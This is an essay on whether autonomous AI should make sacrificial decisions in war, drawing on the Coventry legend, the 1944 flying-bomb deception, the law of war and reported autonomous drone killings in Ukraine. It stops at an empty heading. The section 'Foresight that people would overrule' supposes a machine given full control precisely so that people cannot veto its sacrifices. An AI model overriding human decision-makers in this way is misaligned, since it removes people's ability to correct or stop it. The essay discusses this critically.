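# Whether autonomous AI should be trusted to make sacrificial decisions in war

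## What a sacrificial decision in war is, and what a machine would take over

In war, commanders and governments make a sacrificial decision when they knowingly accept or cause some deaths now to prevent more later. An officer might approve a strike on a rocket launcher although a family lives next door, because the launcher will kill more people if it keeps firing. A general might order a rearguard to hold a bridge so that the rest of the army can escape.

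Armed forces now use software to find targets, and they own weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone switches them on. Philosophers, lawyers and military officers have therefore begun to argue about whether an autonomous AI should also make sacrificial decisions, by choosing whichever course leads to the least total harm. Total harm is the sum of all deaths and injuries that follow from a choice, on every side and over time. The answer may well depend on the kind of sacrifice.

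### Four kinds of sacrifice

The most familiar kind of sacrificial decision is to strike a military target while foreseeing that the blast will also kill civilians. The attacker's own weapon kills them, but their deaths contribute nothing to the purpose of the strike, and the doctrine of double effect gives great weight to that fact.

When a government withholds a warning or a defence, the enemy does the killing, but the government has chosen not to protect people whom an evacuation or a few more guns might have saved. It believes that protecting them would lead to more deaths elsewhere or later. Redirecting an attack goes further, because it kills people who would otherwise have been safe. The enemy still fires the weapon, but the government causes it to hit a smaller group instead of a larger one.

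Commanders also sacrifice their own soldiers, as with the rearguard. Soldiers are legitimate targets for the enemy and have taken on a duty to run risks, so few people think this kind of sacrifice is wrong in itself, though many would object to a particular order. Counting only deaths ignores the differences between this kind of sacrifice and the other three.

### Coventry, November 1940

The best-known story of a withheld warning, about the bombing of Coventry, is false. On the night of 14 November 1940, some three hundred German bombers attacked the industrial city and killed 507 civilians. By then, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German air force messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. According to the story, Winston Churchill, the prime minister, learned the target in advance but made no special effort to save the city, because doing so would have shown the Germans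 that Britain had broken their cipher.

*Myth* (McIver, 2002) traces the claim to three books. F. W. Winterbotham, a former RAF officer writing entirely from memory, claimed in *The Ultra Secret* (1974) that the name Coventry came through in plain text at three in the afternoon before the raid, and that he telephoned it to Downing Street. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill was told two days ahead. According to William Stevenson, writing in 1976, the spymaster William Stephenson brought the warning and advised Churchill to leave the city to its fate. The three versions disagree on when the warning came and who brought it.

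They also conflict with the records of that week. According to Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, the decrypts of 12 November revealed a large raid code-named Moonlight Sonata but gave no destination. Air intelligence listed five possible targets, all in London or the south-east. On the afternoon of the 14th Churchill set off for the country, read the latest intelligence in the car, and had the driver turn back because he expected an attack on the capital. He spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for bombers that did not come. Once the Germans' radio guidance beams pointed to Coventry, the Air Ministry sent aircraft to bomb the raiders' airfields, kept fighters over the city and called in fire engines from the surrounding towns.

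A captured German pilot had in fact mentioned Coventry, and McIver describes a separate decrypt of 12 November that indicated a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. Nobody connected either lead with Moonlight Sonata, but that was a mistake of prediction, not a sacrifice. Gilbert and McIver both wrote for *Finest Hour*, a magazine for Churchill's admirers, so their accounts call for some care. But they cite Air Ministry files, and historians such as Norman Longmate and David Stafford also dismissed the story that Coventry was sacrificed. The story still survives. The Week's *History detective* calls it the "archetypal tale" of what governments will do to protect a secret, and its writer had heard it from people at the top of the intelligence establishment.

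### The flying bombs, summer 1944

The second wartime case is real, though popular accounts and the archives disagree about how it ended. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1s, pilotless flying bombs, at London. *The flying bomb and the actuary* (Shaw and Shaw, 2019) estimates that more than 2,300 fell on the city over nine months and killed about 5,500 people.

The guidance was crude, so German engineers needed to know where the bombs were landing to correct their aim, and they asked their spies in London. Many of those spies were working for the British. *London under attack* (Burri, 2016) reconstructs what followed from government files. The Germans were probably aiming at Charing Cross, in the centre, but their bombs fell short on average, and about ten days into the attack the pattern was centred on Dulwich, some four miles to the south-east. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired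 the committee on home defence, proposed that the double agents report real impacts selectively to suggest that the bombs were flying too far. The Germans would then shorten the range, and the pattern would move about six miles further out, over more thinly populated suburbs.

Officials estimated that this would mean 1,600 fewer civilian deaths a month than letting the Germans think they were on target, and 2,200 fewer than giving them an accurate picture. The Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, were in favour, but the ministers of the War Cabinet refused. They argued that it was not the government's place to authorise something that would bring heavier casualties to parts of south London, and that if the public found out, "their position would be indefensible". They asked the deception staff to confuse the enemy instead.

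A different ending circulates widely. On the websites Forces War Records and Flying Bombs and Rockets, the home secretary, Herbert Morrison, protests that nobody has the right to play God, and is overruled. The two sites quote Morrison differently. The cabinet papers of 28 July and 3 August 1944, which Burri quotes, record a refusal and are much better evidence.

A deception of some sort did go ahead. According to a local London article, *Did MI5 Make More Flying Bombs Land on Putney?*, Sir John Masterman, who ran the double agents, later claimed that it had saved "many thousands of lives". But Masterman was judging his own work, and the same article reports that MI5, the security service, took care to destroy the messages. The suffering of the southern suburbs doesn't prove that the deception worked either, because the bombs were falling short before Findlater Stewart proposed anything.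 *Doodlebug Summer* (2014), a blog post on the episode, notes that some V-1s carried radio transmitters. The Germans could therefore partly check what the agents told them, which limited what the agents could invent.

The figures of 1,600 and 2,200 are therefore forecasts for a plan that ministers rejected, so nobody can compare them with a result. They are also large, since two and a half months at 2,200 a month would equal the entire toll Shaw and Shaw give for nine months of bombing. This comparison does not refute the forecast, which assumed that accurate reports would have brought the bombs onto the crowded centre, but it is a reason not to repeat the numbers as lives saved.

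### Utilitarianism and moral constraints

Findlater Stewart's plan is an unusually pure test of utilitarianism, the theory, given its classic form by Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, that the right act is the one that leads to the most wellbeing overall, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian would judge the plan by how many people suffer and how badly, or by the expected harm where the outcome is uncertain. It does not matter in itself whether a bomb lands in Westminster or Croydon, or whether a government kills people or fails to save them. Side effects also count, so if south Londoners had learned of the plan and lost faith in the war effort, a utilitarian would have had to count that loss too.

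Many people object that morality includes constraints, which are rules against certain acts, such as killing the innocent, that hold even when breaking them would produce a better outcome. Burri gives one such rule, that a government "cannot just kill some of its civilians to protect more numerous others". Redirecting the V-1s would not have been killing in that sense, since the bombs were German, but it would have meant knowingly shifting the attack onto one part of a population that the government owed equal protection. Burri thinks that the ministers were right to take this concern seriously but gave it too much weight, because confusing the enemy did not protect everyone equally either and only made the victims harder to predict. In a later article, *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, Burri again finds that the ministers had a moral reason for their qualms.

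### Distinction and proportionality

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, contains one rule that resembles a constraint and another that calls for weighing. The first, *distinction*, permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians. Aiming at a school is unlawful no matter how much good it would do. For an autonomous weapon, following this rule is first a problem of recognition. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on such weapons, explains that the machine would have to tell combatants from civilians and understand when force is appropriate.

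*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Destroying an ammunition depot might justify some risk to a nearby street, but killing one sentry would not justify levelling the street. Lawyers dispute which harms and advantages count, but the rule clearly does not compare lives lost with lives saved. Terror bombing would be illegal even if it shortened a war and reduced total harm, and an attack may be proportionate even though another course would have killed fewer people.

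Both rules govern attacks, so they don't directly apply to a government deciding where on its own territory an enemy's bombs will fall. A machine that followed them perfectly would still have had no instructions for the V-1 case.

### How much the machine does

A machine can have a large or a small part in a decision to kill, and people often blur the difference in public debate. Decision-support systems have the smallest part. They are software that recommends targets or plans for a person to approve or reject. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and marks possible targets on a screen. A person who must approve each attack is said to be *in the loop*.

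The pace of strikes can make that approval cursory. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran (*Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, Gulf News, 2026). That is about one target every minute and a half, day and night. Rickli gave the campaign as an example of AI's growing use in generating targets.

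When a person is *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships can work this way. It tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires at them automatically, because a crew would often be too slow. *Warfare* nevertheless groups both Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, with weapons that have no human in the loop. It acknowledges that people may be able to intervene in both, but considers their ability to monitor and react feeble compared with the machine's. If an engagement lasts only a few seconds, the person watching has little chance to stop it.

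Under full autonomy, nobody is in a position to intervene. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition that has existed for decades, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal and then dives onto the source, all without modern AI. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe that radar-homing missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. The US Department of Defense defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and explicitly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. A group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a similar definition in 2026, limited to weapons that can cause loss of life.

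The label is broad enough to cover both a landmine and a drone with a trained image-recognition model, and the definition does not require the weapon to weigh any considerations before it attacks.

### The killings reported in Ukraine

By late 2026, two reports had appeared of autonomous drones killing people in the war in Ukraine, each traceable to a single publication. The earlier event, a test around the middle of 2024, became public on 10 June in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its reporter, Matthew Sparkes, got the account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, who called the drones' setting "Terminator Mode". According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and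 two Russian soldiers died.

AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones had no video feed or other link and that the company has not repeated the trial. Without a link, the drones could not have sent back any record of what they attacked. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially maintains that it fields no system able to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The claim about the test is plausible because a small firm could build the technology, but it rests on the word of one man in the drone business.

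There is more evidence about the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The *New York Times* reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them, with no operator in control. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the evidence for this. The drones, a cheap type called Molniya, carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that they said showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

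In this reconstruction, an operator programs a course to a place such as a gas station, and near the end of the flight the software picks out a type of object it has learned to recognize, such as a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the deaths as the first Russia is believed to have caused without a human in the loop.

These findings all come from Ukrainian investigators and officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The American reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show wreckage from the one that killed the three. The absence of an antenna is strong evidence that nobody could steer or stop the drone in flight. It is much less certain that the software chose where it exploded. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental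 Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone exploded after failing to get round a building, and civilians were sheltering close by, so the three may have died because of a navigation failure. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim", and the same may be true of the software.

In both events, people decided before launch whose lives would be at risk and for what, so neither was a sacrificial decision by a machine. The drones near Bakhmut were set to attack whatever they found, and the Molniya was set to search for tanks of gas. Nothing in the reports suggests that either system estimated how many people an attack would kill, or compared that number with anything.

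AFP reported that weapons of this type were not yet in widespread use in November 2026, although analysts said that Russia had used them in Ukraine and that the United States had used them in its attacks on Iran. Meduza reports that Ukraine has been testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, with no reported deaths.

### Which sacrifices machines already touch

Decision-support software already influences which bystanders risk being killed when it selects buildings for a target list, even if an officer makes the final judgment about proportionality. With a fully autonomous weapon, the commander has to make that judgment before launch, without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike or who will be near it.

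Air defence comes closer to a real trade between lives. Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and normally lets it fall if it is heading for open ground, which saves interceptors for rockets that threaten people. Withholding a defence in this way is ordinarily harmless, but if interceptors ran short during a heavy barrage, the same calculation could end up ranking one neighbourhood against another. Debris from a destroyed target can also fall on inhabited areas, as Lundgren and Wood mention, so a system that saves a city centre may kill somebody in a suburb. This is the V-1 problem on a very small scale, with little time for ministers to deliberate.

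There is no public evidence that any state has let a machine make the large strategic choices, such as whether to leave a city unwarned to protect a secret, steer an enemy's bombs from one district to another, or order soldiers to die holding a position. To take over the 1944 decision, a machine would have had to estimate the deaths each false report would lead to, which depended on how German engineers would react to it. It would also have needed a way to weigh those deaths against south Londoners' claim to the same protection as everyone else. Findlater Stewart's staff had already attempted the estimate, and Burri found no sign that the ministers doubted it. The ministers refused because of what the plan would do to south London, and because they would have had to answer for it.

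## The case for letting a machine minimise total harm

Anyone who thinks the lower death toll should have settled the V-1 question will see the ministers' refusal as a failure of nerve that led to more deaths, and may wish a machine had made the decision. The case for handing such decisions to machines draws on several arguments with different premises, but most people who make these arguments favour far less than full delegation.

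### Counting every death equally

The simplest argument starts from the utilitarian premise that everyone counts equally, including people on the enemy's side. Add that twenty deaths are twenty times as bad as one, and that a possible death counts in proportion to its probability, and it follows that the right choice is the one with the lowest expected harm. For any option *a*,

EH(*a*) = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

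where each p is the probability of one possible outcome of *a* and each h is the harm in that outcome. Injuries count too, once somebody has decided how many of them equal one death.

Suppose a commander can strike a launch site today, but the strike will certainly kill 20 civilians. If the commander waits, there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy will launch an attack that kills 200. The expected harm is 20 deaths from striking and 0.3 × 200 = 60 deaths from waiting. To minimise expected harm, the commander should strike.

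Waiting has a 30% chance of leading to 200 deaths and a 70% chance of leading to none. The expected toll of 60 is an average that no single decision can produce, and in seven cases out of ten a strike would kill 20 people without preventing any deaths. Defenders of minimising expected deaths reply that a commander should consider the policy as a whole, since nobody can know in advance which strikes will be unnecessary. Over a hundred such decisions, a commander who always strikes kills 2,000 civilians, while one who always waits can expect about 6,000 deaths.

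Striking would still cause less expected harm than waiting if the commander's estimate of the chance of an attack were almost three times too high, because waiting is better only when that chance is below 10 per cent. But this holds only if the strike ends the threat. If some probability q of an attack remains afterwards, the expected harm of striking rises to 20 + 200q, and the strike is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an attack by more than ten percentage points. A strike that reduced the risk from 30 to 25 per cent would prevent ten expected deaths but cause 20 certain ones.

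The argument so far does not require a machine. A staff officer could do the sum on paper, as Findlater Stewart's staff more or less did. Advocates of using a machine need the further premise that people often choose badly even when the relevant facts are available.

### Fear, anger and the unknown bystander

The best-known support for that premise is *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin argues that robots could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he does not expect any machine to behave perfectly in battle. He considers soldiers' conduct a low standard to beat. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted that they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property. Seventeen per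 cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

A robot would lack some of the causes of this behaviour. It has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire when it cannot identify a target, in situations where a frightened soldier might shoot. It would not act out of rage over a friend's death, as a soldier might. Arkin also expects better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls, and software that combines reports from many sources faster than a person can. Robots working beside soldiers could also record what the soldiers did, and he suspects that their presence alone might improve conduct.

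The survey is good evidence that soldiers under strain behave badly, although it relies on what they were willing to admit and groups property damage with assault. But it doesn't provide evidence that robots would behave better. Arkin himself wrote that it was too early to tell, and he listed distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the daunting problems that remained.

One of Arkin's examples is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. He attributes this partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, and he thinks that robots need not suffer from it. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, use the same case for the other side and blame excessive trust in a machine. In their account, the ship's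 Aegis radar system misidentified the airliner as a fighter, and none of the eighteen people in the command crew challenged it, although the aircraft was broadcasting civilian signals. Removing the crew would prevent scenario fulfilment, but it would not have corrected the radar system's mistake.

A bigger obstacle to citing Arkin in the case for minimising total harm is that his robot would obey the laws of war, and would hold back from an unlawful attack however many lives the attack might save. Drawing on Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians*, he lists the kinds of thinking that lead people to kill civilians in war, and he wants armed machines to have none of them. The list includes revenge, profit, the belief that the killing is strategically useful, and the belief that a group must be sacrificed for a greater good. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) classifies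 his position as consequentialist. In one sense it is, because he wants armies to use the robot in order to save lives, but the robot itself would not choose its targets by adding up lives.

Supporters of a harm-minimising machine also criticise human judgement because feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. People don't grieve ten times as much for 200 strangers as for 20, and loyalty can make the death of one comrade feel worse than either.

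In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) ran five studies with 2,204 participants to look for a more specific distortion. In the first, 464 Americans read about a US pilot in Iraq who could fire a missile at a farmhouse, killing an Islamic State operative who made chemical weapons and a second person inside. When participants read that the second person was an innocent farmer, 24 per cent thought the pilot should fire. When he was another Islamic State soldier, 78 per cent did. When they knew nothing about him, 59 per cent did, which is closer to the figure for the soldier than to the figure for the farmer.

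A repeat in 2020 produced a similar pattern. The researchers then asked 93 more people who they thought the stranger was, and 61 per cent said he belonged to Islamic State. Those who wanted the pilot to fire put the probability of this at 71 per cent on average, compared with 46 per cent among those who didn't. It isn't clear whether the suspicion or the wish to fire came first.

In the second study, participants were told how likely the stranger was to be a civilian, and about four in ten supported the strike even when the chance was 50%. The third study moved the story to a war between two invented countries, and participants found the bombing about as acceptable as before, so hostility to Islamic State probably doesn't explain the results. In the fourth, the bystander was a reporter, and it made no difference whether he was Iraqi or Swedish. Support for the strike depended on whether he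 backed Islamic State and on how far participants agreed with "total war", the view that a whole enemy nation is a legitimate target.

The main effect disappeared in the fifth study, which used British participants. Only a third of them would have killed the stranger, which was not significantly more than the share who would have killed the other bystanders. They still rated him as more deserving of death than anyone except a known enemy soldier. The bias may therefore be largely American. The participants were also members of the public rather than officers who choose targets.

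Danielson and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the unbiased guess about the stranger, but nothing in the story supports that figure. Somebody sitting in a farmhouse with a weapons-maker may well be a colleague. A machine would lack the same information and would also have to assume a figure. Its advantage is that its designers could write the figure down before anybody wanted the strike.

The results also show how far the harm-minimising rule is from ordinary morality. The missile kills two people in every version of the story, and the number threatened by the chemical weapons doesn't change either. If total harm includes deaths on every side, the bystander's identity should hardly matter, except to the extent that an enemy fighter would go on to kill more people. In the 2020 repeat, 54 of the 94 participants who supported the strike did appeal to the greater good. But as well as correcting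 the suspicion of strangers, a harm-minimising machine would override the three-quarters of people who refused to kill an innocent farmer, and they would not accept that they had made a mistake.

### The cost of refusing

If a machine would kill fewer innocent people than soldiers would in the same situation, then an army that refuses to use it bears some responsibility for the additional deaths. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, concludes that there might even be a moral imperative to use such machines. He notes that the campaign group Human Rights Watch has asserted a similar imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities, and argues that the group is inconsistent in demanding a ban on autonomous weapons before anyone has established whether they would protect civilians better.

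The argument depends mostly on the "if". Arkin describes his laboratory's work as baby steps, tested in simulation. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and then only narrow uses alongside soldiers.

In October 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that a drone with Arkin's ethical governor, software that blocks unlawful fire, would not have attacked the hospital by itself, because protected buildings would have been on its no-fire list. That is plausible if somebody had loaded the right coordinates and no operator had overridden the block. But avoiding the hospital is a much easier problem than making a sacrificial decision, because the drone would only have had to recognise a place it must not attack.

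Air combat is similar. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) gives it as an example of a task that autonomous weapons could perform without risking breaches of the law of war. There are few civilians to confuse with enemy fighter jets. The case for delegation is most convincing in settings like this, where the machine would have few sacrifices to weigh.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser makes a related argument, that commanders must not expose their troops to unnecessary lethal risk. Under his principle, quoted in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022), anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must choose means that do not endanger that person's life, unless the danger helps to achieve the goal as safer means could not. The means must also be just and must not make the world worse. Strawser concluded that an army fighting justly has a duty to replace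 crewed aircraft with remotely piloted drones if the drones can do the job as well.

The same reasoning seems to favour autonomous weapons, but Strawser thinks the objections to them are strong enough to override the duty. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, he said, "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible."

Erich Riesen, another philosopher, thinks that Strawser considered too narrow a range of risks. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), he argues that a drone pilot in Nevada is safe from enemy fire but not from trauma or guilt. Riesen extends the duty to cover psychological risk and moral risk, the risk of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful death. Only a weapon that takes the decision away from soldiers would spare them both risks.

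Riesen defends the idea of moral risk by imagining a proposed strike on a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to strike, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers votes. Even if both are equally likely to be right, he prefers the panel because its members share any blame. He thinks blame is like pain, in that one person suffering 100 units is worse than 100 people suffering one unit each. With an autonomous weapon, designers, testers and regulators would share the blame similarly.

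This is an odd argument for anyone who wants to reduce deaths. Riesen requires only that the weapon follow the laws of war as well as an average system with a person in the loop, so it could kill as many civilians as before. He acknowledges that sharing responsibility might make a drone pilot careless, but replies that it cannot affect a machine's behaviour. It could still make the engineers careless, since they too have a small share of the blame. He also argues that robots can risk using non-lethal force because nobody dies when a robot is lost. That would benefit civilians and enemy soldiers, but as he concedes, it applies equally to remotely piloted drones. He claims to have shown only that there are strong reasons for developing autonomous weapons, which other reasons might outweigh.

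Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, applies the argument to military interventions that governments fail to make. In 1994, killers with rudimentary weapons murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 civilians in Rwanda in about a hundred days. Bill Clinton, the American president at the time, later estimated that intervention could have saved 300,000 of them. Wood attributes the failure to act to the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before, and argues that governments could send autonomous weapons with less political will. He may be right about the politics, but machines patrolling Rwanda would have had to tell murderers from victims in crowds where hardly anyone wore a uniform, and people would still have had to decide to send them.

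### What civilians would agree to in advance

Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons, though they deny that adding up lives settles what an army may do. They ask instead what the people at risk could reasonably accept. Suppose country B sends robots to fight in country A and keeps its soldiers at home. A's civilians now face a danger from malfunctioning robots that B's soldiers don't face and that the civilians never agreed to. This looks unfair, but A's civilians were already in danger from B's soldiers. If an army that includes robots exposes them to a lower risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would, every one of them is safer, and it would be strange to object merely because B's soldiers are safer still. Simpson and Müller compare the robots to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are less likely to drown with it than without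 it.

They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why the distribution of risk also matters. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which makes 40 expected deaths. The government can choose among these policies, of which Simpson and Müller added G and H:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Whose risk rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | Nobody's |
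| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | One million people's, fivefold |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 | Nobody's |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 | Nobody's |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but Simpson and Müller object to it because it does so only by making a million people five times as likely to die. H would be the fairest, but robots cannot provide it because they remove all risk from one side's soldiers and cannot do the same for the other side's civilians. That leaves G, which everyone could accept. Simpson and Müller add the condition that r₂ must be as low as the technology allows. They do not claim to know whether robots will be safer for civilians than soldiers are. They note that Arkin expects so, while another researcher, Noel Sharkey, argues the opposite.

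A more radical version of the argument rests on what people would choose if they did not know which group they would be in. In the case of the strike that kills 20 people to remove a 30 per cent chance of 200 deaths, suppose all 220 people must agree on a rule before any of them learns who lives beside the launch site. Under a rule to strike, each of them has a 20 in 220 chance of dying, or about 9 per cent. Under a rule to wait, the chance is 60 in 220, or about 27 per cent. All 220, including the 20 the strike would kill, would therefore vote for it if they cared only about surviving.

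The same people would also prefer F to E, because someone who could turn out to be anybody has better odds under F. The radical version goes further than Simpson and Müller's argument, in which civilians know where they live and accept the robots because nobody's risk goes up. A machine that strikes the launch site, or steers flying bombs towards the suburbs, raises some people's risk. Findlater Stewart's plan resembled F, with residents of the outer suburbs as the unlucky million.

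Justifying the plan by what people would have chosen without knowing their address assumes that the choice still binds them once they know it. The argument is much stronger when people really don't know. A family in 1939 could not have known whether it would be living under the path of the V-1s five years later, and might sensibly have voted for a general rule of minimising deaths. By the summer of 1944, people in Croydon knew they lived under that path, so the argument is weaker for them.

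### Foresight that people would overrule

The most ambitious argument is about a machine far more capable than any staff of planners, which could trace the consequences of a decision through months of moves and countermoves. Since total harm includes later deaths, the best course will sometimes begin with a terrible loss, such as leaving a town undefended so that the war ends sooner. People find such losses very hard to accept because the deaths are close and certain, while the people who will be saved are only a statistic. A machine would not have this reluctance, so if its forecasts were also better than ours, its control would be most useful in the cases where its choice would appal people most.

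Olsthoorn discusses the poet Robert Graves, who in the First World War decided not to shoot an enemy soldier he saw bathing. The philosopher Michael Walzer has written sympathetically about soldiers who hold back in this way. Olsthoorn suggests that such mercy may be tragic, because sparing enemy soldiers can prolong a war and so increase the harm it causes. No one can know whether this soldier's survival made any difference. But a machine that minimised total harm would have to consider the harm that mercy might cause, and might calculate that Graves should have fired.

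The Coventry legend has the same structure, and it may appeal to people partly because it credits a leader with foresight the public could not bear.

Existing claims about machines are much more modest. Arkin says only that robots could combine more information before they fire. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues from speed. French and Lindsay mention a view they consider more nuanced than an appeal to speed alone, that software can take more factors into account than most human minds can weigh at once. None of this shows that a machine could forecast how an enemy will behave months later, and errors may multiply with every step of the forecast. If no person can follow the chain of consequences, nobody will be able to tell a wise sacrifice from a disastrous mistake on the day the machine proposes it.

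### Advice or delegation

Several of these arguments support only letting a machine advise, not letting it decide. The expected-harm formula is a reason to rely on whoever gets the sum right, but an officer who is shown 20 deaths against 60 can act on that comparison. Software could also warn the officer how little anyone knows about the second person in the farmhouse. Fear and anger are harder to correct with advice, because they affect people at the moment of firing. Even so, a device that could block a shot but not order one would prevent much of the harm they cause.

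Strawser's duty doesn't require delegation either, since a remotely piloted drone already keeps the pilot out of danger. Riesen's extension of that duty does require delegation, because soldiers escape the guilt of a decision only if they don't make it. The arguments from the harm of refusing and from what civilians would accept support whichever arrangement kills the fewest innocent people, which could just as well be a person helped by a machine as a machine alone.

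French and Lindsay want AI to serve only as an "option generator", which suggests courses of action and leaves the choice to people. Their main worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. In a flight-simulator study they describe, participants with an automated aid noticed only 59 per cent of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while participants without one noticed 97 per cent of them. An advocate of delegation could use this evidence to argue that if officers approve whatever appears on the screen, their approval adds little but delay. But the study also shows that people are good at catching errors when they have to look for themselves, which is a reason to design the advice so that officers have to check it.

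Only the argument from foresight requires full delegation from the start, because a person with a veto would probably block the sacrifices that the machine was right to propose. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, written at the US Army War College, Pfaff (2020) reasonably argues that armed forces should use systems that operators cannot stop only where commanders can trust them to do at least as well as human soldiers. An army could test this for a single engagement by running trials, but it has no comparable record of how well either soldiers or machines perform when a sacrifice is meant to reduce harm months later.

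## Moral limits on trading lives, whoever decides

Even if an army had such a record and its machine forecast deaths without error, many philosophers would still reject some of the sacrifices it chose, because they object to the trade itself. They would object just as strongly if a general had made it.

### Killing and letting die

Much of this debate goes back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), an essay by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot compared two people who can each save five lives by killing one person. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. A judge faces a mob that will kill five hostages unless somebody is punished for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot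 thought the driver should clearly steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

She explained this by separating negative duties, which forbid us to injure people, from positive duties to help them. The driver will kill somebody whichever way the tram goes, so two negative duties conflict and the driver should do the least injury possible. The judge isn't about to kill anyone, so executing the innocent man would mean injuring one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help. This holds even when the duty to help is at its strongest, since parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children.

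Numbers matter again when every option only withholds help. If one patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a drug, and five others could each survive on a fifth of it, Foot would let the one die. A commander with too few interceptors to cover two districts is in a similar position. Letting people die can still be wrong, and Foot pointed out that someone who starves a child to death is as much a murderer as a poisoner. A government owes its people protection somewhat as a parent owes a child food, so if the Coventry legend were true, Churchill would bear serious blame even though he would not have killed anyone there.

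Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, offers an explanation of the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, based on what it means to own one's body. Bob will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital soon. If a boulder blocks the road, and he can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto a trapped man, he may not push it. If the boulder is already rolling towards the man, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach hospital too late, he may drive on. The man dies in the same way in both cases, and Bob would die if he spared him. In Woollard's view, our bodies would not belong to us if other people could crush them whenever that did more good, or use them whenever a stranger needed help, so we need both protection against harm and some freedom not to rescue.

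Theories with constraints of this kind are called deontological, and they face a puzzle known as the "paradox of deontology" (Bruns, 2021). If killing the innocent is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid one killing that would prevent five others. Foot answers that each of us has a stricter duty not to kill than to stop other people from killing.

Giving up that answer could leave an army open to blackmail. As Foot observed, a murderer known to keep his promises could make it our duty to kill one citizen by threatening to kill two if we refused. An enemy who knew that an army's machine minimised total harm could use the same kind of threat. A utilitarian would reply that giving in to threats invites more of them, so a machine that counted all the consequences would usually refuse. That is probably right, but the citizen's life would then depend on a forecast of how blackmailers behave.

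### Redirecting a threat

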